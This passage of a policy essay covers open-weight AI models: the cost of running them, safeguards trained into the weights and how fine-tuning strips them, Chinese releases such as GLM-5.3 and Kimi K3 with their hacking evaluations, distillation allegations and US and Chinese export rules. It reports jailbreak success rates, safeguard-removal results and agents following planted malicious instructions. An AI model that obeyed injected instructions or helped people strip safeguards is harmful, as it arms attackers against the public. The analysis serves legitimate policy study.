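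A patient user can also run a big model from ordinary computer memory. This works better than the model's size suggests, because many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for a machine costing about $6,000 that could run DeepSeek's R1, a model of 671 billion weights, at 8 bits per weight. The machine produced six to eight tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads. The same parts would cost more now because memory has become much more expensive.

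These costs exclude most people who would have tried LLaMA on a laptop out of curiosity or malice. A medium-sized company, a university department or a criminal group that has collected a few ransoms can still afford them, and they are trivial for a state. Individuals can also get around them by buying access from someone with a suitable server.

Hardware does more to limit how useful a model is to its holder. One server can help one team, but a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need thousands of chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easier to count than files. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips seem the obvious chokepoint. But a shortage of chips would not help much if the danger came from a single conversation about a weapon.

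### Safeguards built in before release

A developer can try to put safeguards into the weights themselves, so that every copy includes them. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor open-weight models after release and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand. But ordinary refusal training gives little protection, because people can remove it cheaply.

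Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues fine-tuned a model during training as an attacker might, measured how much of the safeguard survived, and adjusted the original weights so that more would survive the next attempt. They reported safeguards that held through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. Attackers had been able to remove earlier safeguards in a few steps.

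Qi, Wei and colleagues then tried to reproduce results of this kind, including that one, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the tests could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. They concluded that even researchers acting in good faith can easily overestimate how long a safeguard will last. A test covers only the attacks the tester thought of, while someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying new ones in private for years.

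*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested a different approach, which was to keep a model from ever learning dangerous information so that an attacker would have nothing to uncover. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, the team first filtered out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

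The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this, which was more than ten times better than the existing safeguards that the team compared them with. This is the most encouraging of these results, but 300 million tokens is not a large attack. It took about one part in 1,800 of the compute that went into the original training:

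(5.5 × 10¹¹ tokens) ÷ (3 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1,800

A state laboratory could go well beyond that, and might have better material to train on. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. That weakness may matter more in a stronger model, which can do more with the documents a user finds. The models in the study were also tiny compared with a trillion-weight model, and biology may be an unusually easy subject to filter. It would be harder to remove the knowledge needed for cyberattacks without making the model a worse programmer.

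Before releasing its open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards, and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) reports that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. This kind of test gives a more realistic picture of what the developer is about to release, though it does not make the weights safer. The results can also go out of date, since attackers may have better methods and data a year later.

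European legislators seem to have accepted that safeguards on open models have limits. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have adequate safeguards. According to a recital, these should take account of people getting round them "without significant technical modification", which appears to leave out a user who retrains the model. If people defeat the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, with open-source release mentioned in the recital as an example. A provider that cannot reach the copies would presumably be required to do less.

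Built-in safeguards are likely to reduce the danger from open releases more than the danger from leaks. A company that plans to publish a model can filter its training data and test the result first. A company that plans to keep a model on its own computers may prefer to leave in dangerous knowledge that vetted biologists or security researchers will pay for, and to rely on monitoring to stop everyone else from using it. Someone who steals that model gets the knowledge without the monitoring, and might even take an internal version that the company had not yet trained to refuse any requests. An agreement aimed mainly at leaks would therefore have to set rules for models that companies never intended to release.

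### Waiting for the model to become obsolete

The last possibility is to do nothing and let the leaked model fall behind. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that trend continued, a model that took *C* FLOP to train could be matched after *t* months with:

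*C* × 2^(−*t*/8) FLOP

For the 70-billion-weight model in the first section, *C* was 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years a laboratory would need an eighth of that, and after four years a sixty-fourth, or about 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of what Meta used for the largest LLaMA. Chips also improve, so the cost would fall faster than the number of operations.

The price of using a given ability has been falling even faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. An earlier Epoch study, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones in 2024, and CEPS put the lag at about six months in June 2026. On these figures, a leak from a leading company gives outsiders something they would probably have had within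 a year or two anyway. A government could reasonably regard the loss of that head start as serious but temporary.

However, these trends measure how a model compares with its rivals. A leaked model keeps any dangerous abilities it has, no matter how good later models become. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2036. Better models would reduce the danger only if people used them to build defences, such as faster vaccines or stricter screening of DNA orders.

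Cyberattacks fit the obsolescence argument better, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an old one can exploit. CEPS cites the Stanford AI Index, which reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. A two-year-old model would be of little use against a company that had kept its defenses up to date. But many hospitals, town councils and small firms run software that nobody has updated in years, and an old model could still be used to attack them.

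A cheap hosted model is also an imperfect substitute for a leaked one, even if it is more capable, because its provider can refuse requests and report the customer. Someone planning a crime may therefore prefer the older private copy. Holders of that copy can also improve it with better post-training and better software around it, as LLaMA's users did within weeks. A draft treaty discussed in a later section would cap post-training of existing models. As long as hardware gets cheaper in the long run, more people will be able to afford to run the same weights. An old leak may therefore become more useful to small groups even as it matters less to rival governments.

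The argument that leaked models become obsolete also depends on continued progress, which an international limit would be meant to slow. Suppose states froze training at the level of today's best models and someone leaked one of them a month later. Nobody could lawfully train a much larger model to overtake it, so the leaked copy might stay close to the frontier for years. Better training methods would still let developers get more from the permitted compute and would eventually make the leaked model outdated, but the limit would then no longer be holding abilities where the parties had wanted them.

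## Near-frontier Chinese open releases and how other governments reacted, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and let anyone download its 671 billion weights. Its MIT licence allows people to use, alter and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice, so people who passed R1 on were not breaking the licence. Meta, by contrast, had made researchers apply for access to LLaMA and had forbidden commercial use.

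Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models over the next year and a half, and by August 2026 the best of them was a few months behind the leading American models at hacking. No international agreement forbade these releases, but they are the best evidence so far of how governments judge a country whose companies give strong models away.

### How far behind the models were

The most regular outside measurements of Chinese open models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released Kimi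 K2 Thinking that November. CAISI rated it the strongest Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. On a published mathematics test V4 Pro scored 97%, close to the 100% of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model to published tests, or report only those on which it does well. CAISI had fixed its list of tests before it saw the results.

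To turn scores into months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and fits both so that the chance of a model solving a task is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then compares the ability scores of Chinese models with those of earlier American ones. On the scale that CAISI publishes, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

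3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. So a gap of several months can mean a large difference in capability.

The gap then narrowed. Z.ai, another Beijing company, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, also under the MIT licence. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old.

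CAISI is not neutral. When it published its DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to declare that "American AI dominates". But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests and got similar results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

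### The Kimi K3 assessment

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates and published their results on 23 July as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The agencies used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agencies gave Kimi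 K3 a foothold in the network and ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, but UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also said a real attack would be harder because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

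One success in ten attempts is thin evidence. The true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it were exactly 10%, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried seven times would have about an even chance:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Repeated attempts are inexpensive. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the owner.

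The agencies had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. The public gets versions with these safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in the table, and Kimi K3 may even have been more useful than the American models.

The agencies did not ask Moonshot to withhold the weights. Moonshot published them under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

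### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. It announced the model on 14 August but said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported the warning the same day in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

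Z.ai told users that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai also said that the model's hacking abilities had advanced faster than it expected. A training limit that covers only large new runs could miss such a jump.

Estimates of how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier vary. CAISI put it about four months behind on hacking, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives a longer gap. The difference matters because four months before GLM-5.3, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. No such model was publicly known six or seven months before GLM-5.3.

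Anthropic's own tests support the shorter estimate. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it had a commercial reason to publish this comparison. But GLM-5.3 also gave Irregular, an AI security firm, its strongest result yet from an openly available model. It completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

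Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported this alongside critics' reply that safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model. Both points are sound. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Hugging Face had already used the model's predecessor to investigate a break-in.

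Other governments mostly responded by evaluating the model. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In July, UK AISI had treated the gap as time for defenders to prepare and repeated official advice to improve basic security.

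Some pressure may have influenced the companies anyway. On 24 October Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). It could have been responding to foreign criticism, its own government, or customers.

### Why Beijing allowed the releases

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the Chinese government could have stopped any of these companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials cannot have seen them as an unacceptable risk.

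China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers read too much into this when they took it as a decision in favour of open weights. Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has paired development with security since at least 2014, and the phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before anyone was releasing large language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

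Open release had clear benefits for China. DeepSeek's success showed that China was closer to the frontier than many people had believed, and developers around the world began to build on Chinese models. Some of them may later buy Chinese cloud services. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because users run the model on their own machines and the developer can keep its chips for training. Cheap models that anyone can run also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may please officials who resent American chip controls.

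A release also attracts investors and staff. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI, or roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so the company depended heavily on its reputation.

Webster doubts the common suggestion that Beijing will turn against open models once dissidents can use them, since anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to get through identity checks and surveillance. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change officials' minds. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might come to find such models too dangerous to release, as the United States had. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology,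 but with an exemption for technology already published as open source.

A weakness in Webster's argument is that officials may have failed to act because they were slow or because ministries disagreed, rather than because anyone had weighed the risk and accepted it. These explanations look the same from outside, and a rival government would probably assume that a state with so much power over its companies had chosen not to act.

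### What Washington complained about

American critics have raised several objections to these models, most of which would have applied even if the companies had not published the weights.

The most serious accusation is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. The White House took up the accusation in April, in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

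In an advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies had allegedly hidden behind resellers and proxy services, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and spread their requests over many providers so that none would notice the pattern. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale and secrecy of its use and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

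China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported, and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. The Chinese government also dismissed the September claims (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). Chinese officials were answering a charge of theft and did not have to defend open release, because the advisory had not accused them of wrongdoing over it.

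A company that distils an American model and then publishes its own weights gives everyone some of the American model's abilities, even though no American weights have leaked. Security researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an example, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). The United States might then see China as having given away something it had no right to, but the complaint would still be about how the company got the abilities.

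Security flaws and censorship were prominent in the September 2025 evaluation. NIST reported that agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These findings are warnings to customers about a bad product, and open weights, if anything, reduce some of the risk, because a company can run the model on its own machines and keep its data away from China.

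American officials also worried about market share. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models' openness was part of the problem because it let them spread so fast, but the article treats their spread as a reason for the United States to release more models of its own.

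Only the complaint about misuse concerns the release of weights. UK AISI wrote that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticised Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. UK AISI did not say that anyone had acted wrongfully, and Anthropic is a company rather than a government. Neither accused China of breaking an obligation to other states.

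### What Washington did and did not do

Companies responded fastest. In October 2026 Anthropic described new defences against distillation (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The company stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, added a system that detects bulk extraction, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said that, as a result, outsiders could extract 90 to 99% less reasoning. These measures may slow the next Chinese model, but they cannot affect weights that are already public.

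Congress concentrated on what the government itself buys and uses. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill that two House members introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Defense Department ban models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, compression or distillation. Neither proposal was law in mid-October. The ban on derivatives would be hard to enforce because Qwen alone has so many variants and it is difficult to tell where an altered model came from.

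As of 15 October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from its market or responded to the distillation allegations by adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*). The department had added it in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. The listing did not prevent the company from later building GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, or Americans from downloading them.

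David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences might make government action less urgent. The American government also had a strong reason not to condemn open release as such. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released a model with 501 billion weights in early October, and some people in Washington saw such models as the best answer to China's, while others wanted to restrict American open releases. Because the government had not settled this disagreement, it was poorly placed to tell Beijing that publishing weights was wrong.

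### Blame without a rule

American officials mostly based their accusations on existing rules or interests: terms of use, intellectual property, the security of government systems and commercial competition. No rule covered the publication of weights, so they could not call it a breach. They assessed the danger and told defenders to prepare. On this reading, a treaty banning release would greatly change the diplomacy, because the same act would then give rivals grounds for a formal complaint.

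Governments may also have reacted mildly simply because they did not expect these releases to cause a disaster. If they had, they might have blamed Beijing whether or not a rule existed. Kimi K3 was well short of the frontier, as its evaluators said. GLM-5.3 was a somewhat better test because it was closer to the best American models, and the United States still responded with an assessment rather than a protest about the release. But known harm from the model was limited, so even this case is little evidence of how Washington would react after a serious attack.

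American officials do not draw a consistent line between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. In the April memo they blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". In September the agencies accused named companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered their actions. Press coverage dropped much of this caution. Defense One blamed China itself in the headline of *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, although the sentence it quoted from the advisory was about the companies' own strategy.

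Politicians often go further than the agencies. Lutnick described the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. The FIREWALL Act would exclude a model because its developer falls into a category of foreign entities, whether or not that developer has done anything wrong. This can make sense for procurement, where a buyer only has to decide whom to trust, and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse its government's demands. It is a poor way to decide who broke a treaty, because a rule based on nationality would treat a state that tried to prevent a release the same as a state that arranged it.

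A rival would not need spies to show that the Chinese government knew about these open releases, because the developers announced them in advance. Moonshot announced the date for Kimi K3's weights 11 days ahead, and Z.ai gave two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3. If China had promised to prevent such releases, it would have had time to stop both. Distillation, by contrast, happens behind false accounts, and the American agencies could say only that Beijing was "likely" aware of it.

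## Export rules on model weights in the United States and China

If a company publishes a dangerous model, its government will probably want to say that the company acted on its own. Whether that is convincing depends partly on whether the law gave the government a say in the release. Under American export law, publishing a model's weights takes them outside the regulations. Under rules that the Chinese government proposed in October 2026, publishing the weights of a very large model would count as an export and require a licence, though officials promise to grant it almost immediately.

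The two governments also disagree about hosted access, but on this issue the United States is stricter. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of two hosted models as an export. China's commerce ministry treats such use as outside its export rules.

### The American exclusion for published technology

US export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main set, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's code, the destination and the recipient. Unlisted items can usually be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries and certain banned users.

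If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, U.S. export regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border.

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software. Something is published once its owner makes it publicly available without restricting how people pass it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The owner does not have to ask BIS first. Weights under the MIT licence, like those of DeepSeek's R1, would easily meet this test. The original LLaMA offer probably would not have met it, because Meta chose the recipients and did not let them share the files. This made little difference in 2023, since no entry on the list covered weights.

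The exclusion exists largely because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes it as one of two exclusions that broadly codify the amendment's values of free access to information. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them and people learn little by reading them, so a court might see them as more like a machine than a publication.

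The exclusion already has exceptions. BIS kept control over some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has kept control over files for 3D-printing gun frames, even after someone posts them online. So the United States can treat posting a file as an export. American negotiators could not accurately tell treaty partners that US law rules out a similar exception for weights, though they could fairly warn that a court might strike it down.

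### The NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of letting anyone download the weights of powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on technology policy, published the study in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

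NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the harm that people could do with open weights beyond what they could do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, collect evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if that evidence pointed to greater risk, possibly by restricting the release of some models.

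Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, since there is little point in banning something people can already get elsewhere, but it works less well for a series of releases. A new model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, and once public it becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases the total increase in risk could be large, even though no single release added much. Rival governments could use the same reasoning to excuse their own companies' releases, by pointing to what the other country's companies had already published.

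### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created category 4E091, the first entry on the control list for model weights. The category covered closed models whose training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 16 times as much as the 70-billion-weight model in the first section:

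10²⁶ ÷ (6.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 16

Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies from the United States and a short list of allies.

Published weights were exempt, however much training had gone into them. BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and that the best open models were still weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign laboratory could download something better. A strong open release anywhere in the world, including China, would therefore have allowed American companies to freely export the weights of any weaker closed model.

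*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls, although the rule was meant to protect national security. Under the exemption, a company could have posted its model weights for the whole world without a licence, but would have needed one to email the same controlled weights to a single laboratory in Shanghai.

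BIS had a reasonable defence for treating publication more leniently than private transfer. A private transfer helps only one rival, while publication also helps allies, American start-ups and researchers who look for flaws. But who benefits has little bearing on how dangerous the model is. If the worry is that a stranger could use it to attack a hospital, publishing the weights is worse than sending them to one recipient.

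On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule's requirements, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, including Category 4E091. In the announcement, which the Harvard Law Review essay quotes, BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models and promised a supportive environment for them. The plan described them as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It also described the choice between an open and a closed release as fundamentally the developer's. After a harmful release, an American diplomat could quote that sentence to show that the company had made a private decision, and a foreign diplomat could respond with the rest of the passage to show that the US government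 had wanted companies to release open models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce first used export controls on an AI model to restrict hosted access. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Commerce was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a trick for getting round the models' safeguards against hacking. Ten days earlier, the President had signed an executive order on AI that, by their account, disclaimed any licensing of models.

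The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without writing a general rule or asking for public comment. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds several weaknesses in it. Commerce cited a section of the regulations that covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign national. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited part of the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the regulations, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

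The bigger difficulty was whether anything had been exported at all, because people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly, although an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

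Commerce's best reply would probably have been to point to distillation, in which a company rebuilds much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions. If a foreign company can do this, access to the answers might amount to access to the technology. The essay responds by comparing the answers to object code. The regulations do not treat sharing object code as a release merely because someone might painstakingly recover the source code, so Commerce would have to explain why possible distillation makes a chatbot's answers different. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may take much less effort than reverse engineering, and American agencies later accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

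As a way around the problem, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making another item on the control list. The letter did not rely on this theory. It named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or the items someone could make with them. A legal technology company sued the government over the order on 23 June.

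By the essay's reasoning, Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the weights themselves, because giving someone a copy probably does release technology. An entry like 4E091 would have given it a regular way to control such transfers, but the administration had rescinded the rule a year earlier.

### Switching off a hosted model

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked, and it took only a letter to one company. Anthropic could not separate out its foreign users, so it switched both models off overnight for everyone, including Americans.

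Graylin and Rosenwasser date the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 to the next day. (Other accounts give 16 June, so the company may have announced the model before it published the weights.) Z.ai promised borderless access in its marketing, saying that any business could download the model and run it on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls.

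Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, since the order gave Z.ai a selling point. But a company cannot train a model in a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 more or less ready before Commerce wrote its letter.

Commerce had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by the start of July, and customers could use the model again. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the damage to trust will last longer, since every foreign government and business has now seen that access to an American model can disappear overnight. They also say that the ban locked out most of the American laboratories' engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the regulations do not count as foreign nationals. The order would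 still have affected many employees.

When Commerce reversed its decision, the models became available again, so its mistake, if it was one, only kept them offline for a few weeks. Nobody can undo a release of weights in the same way. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 11 June, Commerce could have shut down the company's own service with an identical letter the next day, but copies of the model would have kept running. A government that waits to see how dangerous an open-weight model turns out to be has usually waited too long to use its export powers.

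The June 2026 order also makes it harder for the United States to convince a treaty partner that it cannot stop an American developer at short notice. The government stopped one in a single evening with a letter, on a doubtful legal basis. If it let a company publish weights, a rival would conclude that it had chosen to allow it.

### Open weights in the American debate since June

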